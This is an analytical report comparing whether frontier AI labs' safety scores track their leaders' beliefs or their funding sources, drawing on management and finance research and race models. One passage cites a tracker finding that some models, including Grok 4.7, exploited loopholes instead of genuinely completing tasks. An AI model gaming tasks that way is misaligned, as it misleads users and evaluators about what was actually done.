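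## Executives, finance and safety in other industries

Comparing Mistral and Safe Superintelligence cannot isolate the effect of their founders' beliefs, because the companies differ in so many other ways. Economists and management researchers can better isolate the effects of leaders and funding in other industries, where they can track thousands of companies and observe what happens when a leader dies or cash runs short.

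Researchers seldom know what a company spends on safety, so they use substitute measures. Those who study leaders usually look at broad policies such as research spending, or at ratings of corporate social responsibility, which covers what a company does for employees, customers and communities beyond its legal duties. Those who study finance can measure safety more directly by counting injuries and crashes.

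### Executives who change employers

In 1984 Donald Hambrick and Phyllis Mason proposed that a company's choices partly reflect the values and experience of its top managers. They reasoned that nobody can take in everything about a large company, so managers' pasts affect which facts they notice and how they interpret them. According to *How much influence do CEOs have on company actions and outcomes?* (Wernicke, Sajko and Boone, 2022), sceptics answered that companies resist change and copy one another, so a new leader can change little.

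Bertrand and Schoar (2003), in *Managing with Style*, tested the idea on large American companies between 1969 and 1999. Researchers can't separate a manager's influence from the firm's if the manager never leaves, so they selected just over 500 executives who had worked at two or more of about 600 firms, for at least three years each time. They then broke down each policy, such as a firm's research spending in a given year, like this:

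policy = year effect + firm effect + current conditions + manager effects + unexplained remainder

The year effect covers what all firms did that year, and the firm effect the firm's own usual level. Current conditions include the firm's size and cash flow. A manager effect is whatever firms that employed the same person still have in common after accounting for these factors.

Without manager effects, the model explained 78% of the variation in research and development spending. Adding effects for chief executives raised this to 79%, and adding those for finance chiefs and other senior executives raised it to 83%. Most of the gain came from executives below the chief executive, so a lab's safety investment may also depend on who runs its research.

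Managers seemed to take their habits with them when they changed firms. For every point by which research spending at an executive's first firm exceeded the model's prediction, spending at the second firm exceeded its own prediction by 0.65 points on average. Bertrand and Schoar then repeated the test as if the executives had joined the second firm three years earlier than they did. The figure fell to 0.09, so most of the change came after the executives arrived.

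Bertrand and Schoar did not claim to have shown cause and effect, because companies don't choose executives at random. Later researchers reran the analysis after randomly assigning managers in the data to firms where they had never worked. These invented careers generally explained company policies about as well as the real ones. The original results may therefore reflect noise, which a model with hundreds of manager effects can easily fit.

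### Personal values and corporate responsibility

Research spending is a weak indicator of a leader's values. In *CEO Materialism and Corporate Social Responsibility*, Davidson, Dey and Smith (2019) used a better one, chief executives' personal spending. They classed executives who owned luxury cars, boats and houses as materialistic and the others as frugal.

Which chief executive ran a company explained 59% of the variation in responsibility scores, compared with 23% for which company it was. Davidson (2016) summarised an earlier version of the study, in which the scores covered product safety, the environment, employee relations, diversity and community. Companies with materialistic leaders scored lower on all five. Scores rose when a frugal chief executive replaced a materialistic one, and fell when the reverse happened or when a sitting chief executive became more materialistic.

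This approach avoids the circular reasoning of inferring a leader's beliefs from the lab's own safety work, because a leader's private purchases are separate from company policy. But materialism accounted for only about 15% of the chief executives' influence on the scores. A leader might also buy a boat with a bonus for cutting costs, in which case the cost-cutting would explain both the boat and the lower score.

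Wernicke and colleagues estimated the chief executive's share at about half of what Davidson and his co-authors found. The usual methods compare each leader with the firm's average over the whole period, but Wernicke and colleagues compared each leader with the predecessor. If a firm scores 5 under its first chief executive, 10 under the second and 12 under the third, its average is 9. The second leader's improvement is therefore 1 by the usual methods and 5 by theirs. They studied 1,199 chief executives at 819 American firms scored by the rating agency KLD, and repeated the analysis on a smaller sample with ratings from the Asset4 database.

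| Source of variation in responsibility scores | KLD, 1993–2015 | Asset4, 2004–2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 3.9% | 3.0% |
| Industry | 4.1% | 12.1% |
| State of the firm before the leader arrived | 33.8% | 42.7% |
| Chief executive | 29.8% | 30.3% |
| Unexplained | 28.4% | 11.9% |

KLD records good works and problems separately, and chief executives explained only 21% of the variation in problems. This lower figure is probably the better guide for AI safety work, which is mostly about preventing harm. It may still be too high, because the method attributes any change at a firm during a chief executive's tenure to that executive, including changes that a lawsuit or an accident would have forced anyone to make.

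### When a board hires a leader to fit its plans

Suppose the board of a chemical company decides, after a fatal explosion, to double spending on safety. It appoints a chief executive who has run safe plants, and spending doubles within a year. The board had decided on the increase before it met her, and would have hired someone similar if she had declined. She would still look like the cause, because the increase followed her arrival and matched her record at her previous firm.

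Bertrand and Schoar's check on timing does not solve this problem because, as they acknowledged, a board might decide on a change first and carry it out only once the new manager has arrived. The new leader may still be necessary, since a board can't run a safety programme itself. But in that case the decision to invest came from the board, and explaining why the company became safer would require knowing what changed the directors' minds.

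Google's reorganisation of DeepMind could mislead observers in the same way. If safety's share of the lab's work shrinks under Koray Kavukcuoglu's leadership, the timing will make his priorities look like the cause, even though Google's push for a better Gemini would explain both his promotion and the decline.

To separate leaders' influence from the board's, Fee, Hadlock and Pierce (2013), in *Managers with and without Style*, studied departures that boards had not chosen. When a chief executive dies, for example, the board may not want to change direction. If leaders' personal views determine policy, the successor's views will differ and policy should swing more than usual, up at some firms and down at others. If the board determines policy, it will look for a similar person and little will change. Quigley et al. (2017) explain why a similar person might be easy to find. Executives absorb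 a company's norms and practices as they rise, so the available candidates may be much alike.

*Managers Who Lack Style*, an early version of the research, covered 8,615 firms from 1990 to 2007 and counted leaders' departures due to death, health problems and, in some tests, ordinary retirement, according to Small (2011). Fee, Hadlock and Pierce found no significant abnormal changes in growth, investment, debt or profitability after these departures. In the published paper, *Managers with and without Style*, they did find unusually large policy changes after other departures, where the board may have wanted a change. These changes were larger when the firm probably had more candidates to choose from. Fee and colleagues took this as a sign that leaders do affect policy, but in ways that boards foresee and select for. They also concluded that managers do not carry their styles from one employer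 to the next, which contradicts Bertrand and Schoar.

Jenter, Matveyev and Roth (2023), in *Good and Bad CEOs*, have since revived the case that individual leaders matter. They found 449 chief executives of listed American companies who died in office between 1980 and 2012, 152 of them suddenly. Share prices barely moved on average in the four days around a sudden death, but they fell by at least 13% in a tenth of cases and rose by at least 11% in another tenth.

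Similarly, profitability did not change on average after sudden deaths, but it rose at some firms and fell at others by more than usual. Fee and colleagues studied only 109 deaths and combined sudden ones with those that followed an illness. Jenter and colleagues found no unusual spread in performance after deaths that followed an illness, so combining the two kinds may have hidden the effect.

Founders mattered more than other chief executives. Their company's shares fell by about 6% on average when a young founder died suddenly, and rose by about 7% when an old founder did. Jenter and colleagues suggest that founders have more control or are harder to remove, which would magnify the effects of both good and bad leadership. Their results concern profits and share prices, which a leader can affect without affecting safety.

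Wernicke and colleagues used the same approach for responsibility ratings, repeating their analysis on 359 changes of leadership caused by death, ill health or natural retirement. Chief executives still accounted for 27% of the variation in ratings. Boards chose the successors but had not chosen to change leaders, so a plan to change policy is a less likely explanation for the result.

Cai, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Is ESG a Managerial Style?*, tried to separate boards' choices from leaders' influence. (ESG, short for environmental, social and governance, covers much the same ground as corporate responsibility.) Companies whose chief executives had worked for a nonprofit scored higher on responsibility than others in their industry, filed more green patents and released fewer toxic chemicals. But the share of chief executives with this background at 1,500 large and medium-sized American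 companies rose from about 8% in 2000 to nearly 35% in 2019, as companies came to care more about the environment. Companies that already had a social responsibility committee were also more likely to hire them. Boards were evidently choosing these leaders partly to carry out existing plans.

Cai and colleagues then looked at companies that lost a leader with nonprofit experience through sudden death, ill health or personal reasons, and hired a replacement without it. Their responsibility scores fell compared with those of companies where neither the old nor the new leader had such experience. The fall was larger when the board had few candidates to choose from, which made it harder to find a match. If boards were fully in control, losing one leader should have made little difference.

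Leaders therefore seem to have more independent influence on responsibility ratings than on investment or debt. This may be because boards watch acquisitions and borrowing closely, since mistakes there can ruin a company, but leave charitable giving or emissions targets to the chief executive. A board could also pay little attention to a small safety team, though that would change if the team became large enough to delay an important product.

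### Money, injuries and crashes

In a 1990 paper, Nancy Rose compared 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986 and found that the less profitable ones tended to have more accidents, particularly if they were smaller. An airline that is losing money might spend less on maintenance or training. But bad management might also cause both low profits and accidents, so the link does not prove that a lack of money caused the accidents.

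Jonathan Cohn and Malcolm Wardlaw (2016) found that workplace injury rates rise when a firm suddenly loses cash and fall when it suddenly gains some. Injury rates also rise as a firm relies more on debt. An earlier draft, *The Effect of Firm Finances on Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2013), compared individual workplaces with themselves over time, so permanent differences between workplaces could not explain the result. The gains and losses of cash plausibly came from outside the firm, and they affected injuries most at firms with more debt.

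Wardlaw told The Safety Mag that firms with cash problems often service their debt "at the expense of softer claims that are more difficult to value". They may put off replacing an old machine because interest is due now and the machine might not hurt anyone until next year. Cohn and Wardlaw also found that a firm's value falls substantially as its injury rate rises, so firms that save money by delaying safety spending are probably hurting their shareholders.

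In a 2012 working paper, Harrison Hong, Jeffrey Kubik and José Scheinkman found a similar pattern in corporate responsibility. During the technology bubble of the late 1990s, high share prices made it easier for firms that had been short of money to raise more, and their responsibility scores rose compared with those of firms that had never been short. Shareholders who bought during the bubble presumably wanted profits, but their money also funded corporate responsibility.

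Financiers' powers over a company can also affect its safety. Loan agreements contain covenants, which are conditions such as a limit on the borrower's total debt. If a borrower breaks one, the lender can demand early repayment, which gives it a great deal of influence over how the company operates. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) presents evidence that workers suffer more injuries after lenders gain this influence, and attributes the increase to pressure to cut costs. Earlier research had mostly treated lenders' intervention as good for the company, and it may still serve the lenders' interests.

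Cohn, Wardlaw and Nicole Nestoriak found that injury rates fell significantly after private-equity buyouts, even though the added debt should raise them. A buyout fund usually borrows much of the purchase price and makes the company responsible for repaying it. The researchers argue that a company no longer listed on the stock market is under less pressure for short-term results and can concentrate on running its operations well. Consistent with this, Judson Caskey and Bugra Ozel found more injuries at listed companies that only just met or beat analysts' profit forecasts, which suggests that some managers had cut back on safety to reach the target. Injuries may also have fallen because buyout funds pick companies whose operations are easy to improve.

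Buyout funds, like the venture capitalists behind AI labs, are outside investors that expect high returns. Their ownership can evidently be associated with better safety, perhaps because a buyout fund owns the company outright and can wait several years before selling it. Neither debt nor outside ownership has a fixed effect on safety, and how urgently owners and lenders want their money back may matter more than either.

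*Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) found that prosperity can make work more dangerous. It studied American metal mines, whose income changes with world prices that no single mine controls. When prices rose, so did injuries and violations of safety rules. An hour of production is worth more during a boom, so stopping to repair equipment or train staff costs more. But extra cash reduced injuries when it came without a rise in the value of a mine's output. The mines therefore spent some spare money on safety, but the incentive to produce more was usually stronger.

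### Leaders with more room to act

In 1987, Donald Hambrick and Sydney Finkelstein offered a way to reconcile the two sides of the debate over how much leaders matter, arguing that leaders matter in proportion to their discretion, which depends on the industry, the organisation and the leader's own character. The chief executive of a software company, for example, has far more products and strategies to choose from than the head of a regulated water company.

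Wernicke and colleagues tested this prediction on corporate responsibility. They ranked industries by discretion, using scores from earlier research, and compared the top 40% with the bottom 40%. In a second test, they sorted chief executives by the financial cushion each had inherited, measured by comparing the firm's short-term assets with its short-term debts.

| Type of discretion | Chief executive's share, low discretion | Chief executive's share, high discretion |
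|---|---|---|
| Industry | 27.0% | 32.7% |
| Spare resources | 27.0% | 32.9% |

The differences are in the predicted direction but modest. Leaders explained more than a quarter of the variation even where they had little discretion, so either they had more freedom than these measures showed or the method overstates their influence everywhere. A financial cushion is also a crude measure of discretion, because a company can have plenty of cash and a board that closely supervises its executives' decisions.

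The second test examined finance and leadership together. Responsibility scores depended more on who was in charge when a company had spare money. A leader can use that money to improve the company's conduct or ignore the subject entirely, and the average score at rich firms hides this difference because generous and indifferent leaders partly offset each other. Researchers who find that richer companies behave better on average, as Hong and his co-authors did, may therefore be averaging across companies whose leaders wanted to do good and companies whose leaders didn't care.

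### How far the findings carry over to AI

More than 3.5 million workplace injuries and illnesses occur in the United States each year and cost an estimated $250 billion, according to Carrier Management (2016). Injuries are common enough that researchers can measure whether safety spending works, and a factory manager who cuts it is likely to see the consequences. No AI system has caused a disaster on the scale that some lab leaders fear, so nobody can check how much a lab's safety research has reduced the chance of one.

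Leaders' beliefs may therefore matter more at AI labs than in factories. Two factory managers with the same injury figures will probably agree roughly on how dangerous the plant is. Elon Musk and Arthur Mensch disagree about whether AI could destroy humanity, and no accident statistics can show which of them is right, so leaders have to rely on their own judgement.

Wardlaw pointed out to Insurance Journal (2016) that injured workers and their employers share the cost of an accident. Preventing injuries therefore saves a firm money. If it neglects prevention, it may do so only because it is short of cash, and more money would then solve the problem. Most victims of an AI catastrophe would have no connection to the lab, so extra money alone might not lead a lab to prevent one. The results on injuries should apply best to work that customers and courts give labs a reason to do, such as protecting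 private data, and least to research on controlling much more powerful systems.

Corporate responsibility is closer to AI safety because much of it benefits outsiders. But companies can improve their responsibility ratings by publishing policies, a weakness the AI Safety Index shares. Cai and colleagues partly addressed this by checking toxic emissions and employees' reviews of their companies, though researchers studying AI labs have no measure as direct as emissions.

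Banks may be the closest parallel, because a bank can look healthy for years and then fail at great cost to people who never invested in it. Bushman, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Bank CEO Materialism*, used the same idea of judging leaders by their possessions to study tail risk, the chance of rare but very large losses. According to Roberto (2017), in *Do Materialistic CEOs Take More Risk*, they examined 445 chief executives at 284 banks from 1992 to 2013, and counted a leader as materialistic if he or she owned a car worth more than $75,000, a boat longer than 25 feet or a house worth over twice the local median. Banks with materialistic leaders had weaker risk management and more tail risk. This supports the idea that a leader's values affect protection against rare disasters, although banks could have chosen such leaders because they wanted to take more risk.

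That objection is weaker for founders such as Mark Zuckerberg, Musk and Dario Amodei, because no board hired them to carry out an existing plan. But investors chose which founders to fund, and a founder too cautious to attract their money would never have built a large lab. Comparing only frontier labs therefore leaves out founders whose caution kept them from raising enough money.

The mining results apply more directly to AI labs. Growing demand for AI gives labs more money, but it also makes every chip more valuable to product teams, just as higher metal prices made each hour of digging more valuable. OpenAI's Superalignment team had trouble getting computing power while ChatGPT was growing quickly. The mining results suggest that a lab may protect its safety work better when it receives money that doesn't depend on selling more, such as a large sum raised from shareholders in advance.

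## What the labs have in common and where they differ

Only a handful of labs build frontier AI, so researchers can't compare thousands of companies as they can in other industries. Four of these labs cover every combination of a leader who is worried or sceptical about AI risk with funding from venture capital or a parent company, so they offer the simplest test of the two explanations.

### Four labs in a two-by-two table

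The scores below come from the Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 index. When the institute collected its evidence, Demis Hassabis still ran Google DeepMind and Anthropic had not yet listed on the stock market.

| | Venture-funded | Parent-funded |
|---|---|---|
| Worried leader | Anthropic, 2.66 | Google DeepMind, 2.01 |
| Sceptical leader | Mistral, 0.33 | Meta, 1.32 |

The labs with worried leaders score on average 1.51 points, or about a grade and a half, higher than those with sceptical leaders. The parent-funded labs score only 0.17 points higher than the venture-funded ones. On these figures, leaders' beliefs seem to matter about nine times as much as funding source.

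The average difference between funding sources is small only because two opposite differences largely cancel out. Of the labs with worried leaders, the venture-funded one scores 0.65 points higher, while of those with sceptical leaders, the parent-funded one scores 0.99 points higher. The gap between worried and sceptical leaders is 2.33 points at the venture-funded labs and only 0.69 at the parent-funded ones. Funding may therefore affect how much a leader's beliefs matter, even if it has little effect on the average score.

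xAI complicates the comparison. Elon Musk warns of AI risk, so it belongs with the worried leaders, but its funding is hard to classify. Private investors paid for it until SpaceX bought it in February 2026, and SpaceX then needed outside money too. The next table tries it both ways, averaging the scores of labs that share a cell. The last row leaves xAI out and uses the letter grades for risk assessment, converted to numbers.

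| Version | Worried minus sceptical | Parent-funded minus venture-funded | Belief gap, venture-funded labs | Belief gap, parent-funded labs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four labs, overall score | 1.51 | 0.17 | 2.33 | 0.69 |
| With xAI as venture-funded | 1.01 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 0.69 |
| With xAI as parent-funded | 1.17 | −0.17 | 2.33 | 0.01 |
| Four labs, risk assessment only | 1.65 | 0.65 | 2.30 | 1.00 |

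Adding a single lab cuts the overall belief difference by up to a third. If xAI counts as parent-funded, the belief difference among parent-funded labs disappears, and venture-funded labs score slightly higher on average than parent-funded ones. The overall belief difference is at least one point in every version of the comparison, but the funding difference changes in size and direction.

The risk assessment grade is a useful check because it depends less on leaders' warnings and legal structures. The gap between labs with more and less worried leaders is slightly larger on this grade, so it doesn't come only from labs scoring higher on the index when their leaders express worry.

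OpenAI is missing from the table because it would share a cell with Anthropic. Including it would change the two differences only slightly, to about 1.4 and 0.3. DeepSeek is missing because its founder has said too little about the danger to be classified, and Safe Superintelligence is missing because the institute doesn't grade it.

### What so few labs cannot prove

If leaders' beliefs had no effect, choosing two of the four labs at random as the ones with worried leaders would still pick the two highest scorers one time in six. With xAI included, two of the ten ways to divide the five labs into three with worried leaders and two with sceptical ones give a difference in average scores at least as large as the real one. Both probabilities are above the one-in-twenty threshold that researchers usually use.

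The four labs also differ in much more than belief and funding. Mistral is the only European company among them, has far less money than the others, and lets customers download its models. It told Axios that the institute's approach penalises open models, because the businesses that use them can add the safety controls they need. That is a fair point, since no measure of a lab's own investment would capture safety work done by customers. But DeepSeek and Z.ai also release open models, and both scored higher than Mistral.

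The reviewers' own opinions could also affect their judgments. Axios points out that several are prominent researchers and campaigners with serious concerns about advanced AI. They may find a plan more convincing when it comes from a leader who shares those concerns.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' written safety policies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere, a Canadian lab, came last with 8%, although both relied on private investors. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would score 54%, so even Anthropic's worried leaders had not adopted many practices that other labs had already shown to be feasible. These scores are not fully independent of the index, because the institute uses the same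 group's criteria to organise its evidence on frameworks.

Tests of the models themselves give a different ranking. In Gray Swan's December 2026 tracker, models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the top seven places for completing tasks without exploiting loopholes, according to iAfrica. xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated on 50.9% of the tasks, and a Google DeepMind model cheated even more often. All four labs have or recently had leaders who warn about AI, so stated beliefs can't explain the difference. Funding fits these results better, since xAI and Google DeepMind belong to larger companies, but it doesn't explain why Google's models were the best at resisting hidden malicious instructions in another test. Gray Swan's co-founder Zico Kolter chairs OpenAI's safety committee, which is a possible conflict of interest. Gray Swan says that it funds these tests independently and controls the findings.

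### How the scores have changed

Comparing a lab with its own past removes the influence of factors that stay the same, such as its country and founders. Three editions of the index make this comparison possible for seven companies. The Summer 2025 scores come from the Future of Life Institute, and the middle column comes from its *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025).

| Company | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Change over the year |
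|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 | +0.02 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 | +0.18 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 | +0.25 |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 | +0.26 |
| xAI | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 | −0.58 |
| Z.ai | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 | +0.26 |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 | +0.10 |

Meta's score rose from 1.06 to 1.32 while its money still came from advertising and Mark Zuckerberg still had voting control, so funding can't explain the rise. Google DeepMind and Z.ai gained about as much over the year, but Meta gained nearly all of it after Winter 2025, when the score of every other company in the table fell. Meta's grade for safety frameworks went from D+ to C- in that half-year, which fits the earlier finding that Californian law shaped its new policy.

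xAI's score fell from 1.23 to 0.65. Nearly all of that fall came after Winter 2025, in the same half-year that SpaceX bought the company, while Musk stayed in charge. A believer in the funding explanation could hardly ask for better timing.

But in those months users also made the sexualised images of real people, and many staff left xAI. xAI also didn't return the institute's survey, which probably lowered its grades directly. Almost half of the survey's 35 questions and three of the four governance indicators concern whistleblowing, and xAI's governance grade fell from D to F. Returning the survey is one of the ten indicators for information sharing, where xAI fell from C to D.

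Part of the decline came before the sale. The Future of Life Institute lowered xAI's grade for current harms from a D+ in summer 2025 to an F in Winter 2025. But xAI's risk assessment grade improved from F to D- over the full year, probably because the company had started to publish some test results.

DeepSeek gives the strongest reason for caution about attributing changes in score to leaders or funding. Its score rose by 0.65 points in one half-year and fell by 0.55 in the next, under the same founder and before it took money from outside investors. A score can move that far without a change of leader or funding, so xAI's fall of 0.52 over the same months doesn't show that its new owner caused it.

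The institute also changed its method between editions. It used 33 indicators in Summer 2025, 35 in the winter and 37 in Summer 2026, and the panel grew from six reviewers to seven. The two newest indicators cover major safety incidents and military use. Both are in the current harms domain, the only one where Meta's grade fell over the year, so Meta's overall grade might have risen more without them. The institute moved its lobbying indicator from governance to information sharing, which makes grades in those two domains hard to compare over the year.

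A change in funding can have little effect on a lab's score, as OpenAI's case shows. OpenAI removed the cap on investors' returns in its October 2025 restructuring. Its Winter 2025 score was higher than its Summer 2025 score and has barely changed since. However, the restructuring also gave the nonprofit new formal powers over safety, so it was not simply a move towards profit.

### How discretion could combine the two explanations

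The first table showed a much wider gap between worried and sceptical leaders at venture-funded labs. Discretion is a plausible reason. Dario Amodei can act on his fears because investors can't outvote Anthropic's founders, whereas Hassabis needed the consent of Google's executives. A simple formula illustrates how this would work:

safety share = d × (share the leader wants) + (1 − d) × (share funders accept)

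Here d is the leader's discretion, which ranges from 0 (the leader has no say) to 1 (nobody can overrule the leader). The formula is only an illustration, since nobody has measured these quantities at a real lab. The table assumes that funders accept a safety share of 2%.

| Leader | Safety share when d = 0.9 | Safety share when d = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Worried, wants 20% | 18.2% | 7.4% |
| Sceptical, wants 1% | 1.1% | 1.7% |
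| Gap between them | 17.1 points | 5.7 points |

With less discretion, the worried leader's safety share falls by more than half, while the sceptic's rises slightly. The gap between them shrinks to a third of its original size, much as the real gap in scores is smaller among parent-funded labs than among venture-funded ones.

The match with the index is only partial, because a lab's type of funding is a poor guide to its leader's discretion. Zuckerberg runs a parent-funded lab and nobody can remove him, so the formula predicts that Meta's safety share will be close to what he wants. If he wants little, something else must explain why Meta scores one point higher than Mistral. Musk also has great discretion, so the formula would imply that he wants a small share, despite his warnings about AI.

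The formula also shows that giving lab leaders more independence does not always improve safety. If investors insisted on 5%, the sceptic who wants 1% would provide 1.4% with high discretion and 3.8% with low discretion. Strong investors would therefore improve safety at that lab but reduce it at one whose leader wanted 20%.

The amount a lab spends on safety depends on its total budget as well as the share it gives to safety. A lab that spends 18.2% of a $2 billion budget on safety spends $364 million, while one that spends 7.4% of $10 billion spends $740 million. A leader worried about AI might therefore accept a parent company's control in return for its money and get about twice as much safety research done. DeepMind's founders made roughly this bargain, though the lab's larger budget also pays for faster progress on the systems they fear.

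Real funders probably don't compromise with leaders as neatly as the formula suggests. A parent company might allow any safety investment up to 5% and refuse anything above that, so a leader who wanted 20% would get 5%, while one who wanted 4% would get the full 4%. Leaders' discretion also varies by decision, so a lab can have excellent safety research and still release its products too early.

### How beliefs and funding change each other

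Leaders' wishes, funders' limits and discretion also affect one another. Founders choose their investors when they can. Anthropic's early money came largely from people who shared its founders' fears, and DeepSeek's founder made most investors give up their votes. Owners also choose leaders. Google put Koray Kavukcuoglu in charge of its lab when it wanted better products sooner.

Commercial success can also change what leaders believe, which may be why founders sounded more optimistic as their companies grew. A founder with a large fortune in AI shares has a strong financial incentive to believe reassuring arguments, and may not notice its influence.

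It therefore matters when founders seek control. Anthropic's founders secured it while they were raising money, whereas DeepMind's sought independence after selling the company, when they had little bargaining power left. A founder's fears probably have the most influence in a lab's first years, before its costs grow large.

### Why four labs weakened the same promise

Neither funding nor leaders' beliefs explain the weaker pause commitments at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, because these labs differ in both.

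Anthropic's promise to pause now depends on what competitors do, and OpenAI's framework lets it adjust its requirements in response to competitors. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers concluded that developers in general are not bound to apply their rules strictly when competitors don't, which encourages "a collective race to the bottom". Stelling and colleagues noticed the same danger in 2025, when several companies were already measuring their models' risk relative to that of competitors' models.

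Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) used a simple mathematical model in *Racing to the Precipice* to show how rivalry alone could have this effect. In the model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has an ability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

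Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's ability, including its own. They all choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ, and each extra win is worth s × e to it. The cost is a higher chance of disaster in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

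s × e / μ = 1 / n, and therefore s = μ / (e × n)

If this value is more than 1, every team takes full precautions. Armstrong and colleagues also derived formulas for teams that know only their own ability and for teams that know everyone's. The table below shows the results of their three formulas with μ set to 2.

| Teams | Enmity | Chance of disaster, abilities unknown | Chance of disaster, teams know their own ability | Chance of disaster, teams know everyone's ability |
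|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Disaster becomes more likely as the number of teams grows and as they become more hostile to each other. It also becomes more likely when teams know more about each other's progress, because a leading team that sees a rival close behind will cut precautions to stay ahead, while one with a comfortable lead can be careful.

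Every team in this model knows exactly how likely a disaster is and wants to avoid it, and none has impatient investors. Yet five hostile teams cause a disaster about two times in three. A worried leader with patient funders could behave the same way.

Enmity may even be higher among worried leaders. Geoffrey Irving said that Hassabis, Altman and Amodei each think the world is safest if he himself builds powerful AI first. A leader who believes this will see a rival's success as a serious danger, and will take more risks to prevent it than a leader who thinks AI is harmless and that coming second only costs money.

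The model also gives a reason to question OpenAI's plan to publish its models' progress so that rivals can judge how far ahead it is. On its own, this information would encourage all the labs to take more risks if it showed that the race was close. Publishing it could still be worthwhile as part of an agreement to slow down, because labs could hardly monitor such an agreement without it. The model doesn't include these agreements, though Armstrong and colleagues recommend joint projects and building trust to reduce enmity.

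The real race is less extreme. Labs release a new model every few months, and a lab whose model causes harm can lose customers or face lawsuits, so even labs that are behind have some reason to be careful. Many lab leaders talk as if a single winner will take everything. That assumption may also be wrong, but their expectations still affect how they behave.

### Testing rivalry in an experiment

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) put pairs of participants in a race of this kind. In each round, players chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and earned them more immediately. Unsafe choices also raised a player's chance of a setback after winning or tying the race, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The race lasted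 at least five rounds and then had a one-in-five chance of ending each round, so nobody knew how long it would last.

The researchers predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but found no significant difference. A separate measure of players' willingness to take risks didn't predict their choices either. Players were much more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so, and those who were behind chose it more often than those ahead.

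The results on opponents and falling behind come from analyses that the researchers added after their original predictions failed, so they need repeating. The effect of race position was also statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis. The effect of the opponent's last move was more robust.

The experiment supports the idea that a cautious person will often copy a reckless rival, which may explain why the same promise disappeared from four companies' policies even though their leaders have little else in common. It doesn't show that beliefs are irrelevant at AI labs, because Fernández Domingos and Han told every player the true level of risk, whereas lab leaders disagree about it, and a player's setback harmed nobody else.

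### Other reasons to weaken a promise

Rivalry between labs could explain the weaker pause commitments, but so could their models' progress toward the danger thresholds. In 2023, a lab could easily promise to stop at a dangerous threshold because its models were nowhere near it. As the models approached the threshold, the promise became harder to keep. This would have been true even for a lab without rivals, although such a lab would have lost much less by keeping its promise.

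California's SB 53 may also have unintentionally encouraged labs to weaken their commitments. The state can now fine a large developer for breaking its own framework, so company lawyers have a reason to remove firm promises from it. The law can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI introduced its clause about competitors in April 2025, before the law passed.

The weakening extends well beyond promises to pause. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions of companies' safety frameworks and found that 75% of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. The companies' announcements left out 70% of the weakenings in whole or in part, compared with 52% of the strengthenings.

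The 75% figure is probably somewhat too high, because Zhu counted a commitment as weaker even if it had also become stronger in another respect. A Claude model did the first round of classification, and he checked about a third of its decisions individually. Using Claude is awkward in a study that includes Anthropic, its developer, but repeated runs gave similar results, and the index's reviewers found changes in the same direction.

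How openly a company discloses changes to its safety policy doesn't follow its leader's stated beliefs. The leaders of Anthropic and xAI both warn of catastrophe, but the two companies handle revisions differently. Since version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic has published a marked-up copy that shows every edit. In Zhu's collection, xAI had revised its framework four times without saying what it had changed.

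### Can rivals agree to slow down together?

If rivalry is the cause, a single lab can't remove it by hiring a more worried chief executive or finding more patient investors. Labs would have to act together, and antitrust law, which stops companies from agreeing to compete less, may forbid that. The Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* reports that Amodei thinks a joint slowdown could breach antitrust law and that the government would need to issue a narrow waiver. Someone has already sued Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google for allegedly agreeing to improve their products more slowly.

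The White House accord of 29 September 2026 might help. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed it. They promised to monitor their models during training and use, set up an internal team to oversee this work, invite outside assessments, and have a committee of independent directors receive the results. The Center for AI Safety thinks these promises add little to what the labs had already offered. It gives more weight to a line saying the companies will meet regularly to set safety standards, which might work as the waiver Amodei wanted.

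Zuckerberg and Musk signed the same text as Amodei, which shows that a signature is weak evidence of what a leader believes when the promise is voluntary and rivals sign too. The shared signatures may also show that leaders with very different views will accept a safety measure as long as it doesn't put them at a disadvantage.

### Laws, incidents, employees and customers

Law has the clearest effect on what labs publish. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published or updated fuller safety frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached. These companies differ in their leaders' beliefs and their funding sources, so a shared legal duty is the natural explanation.

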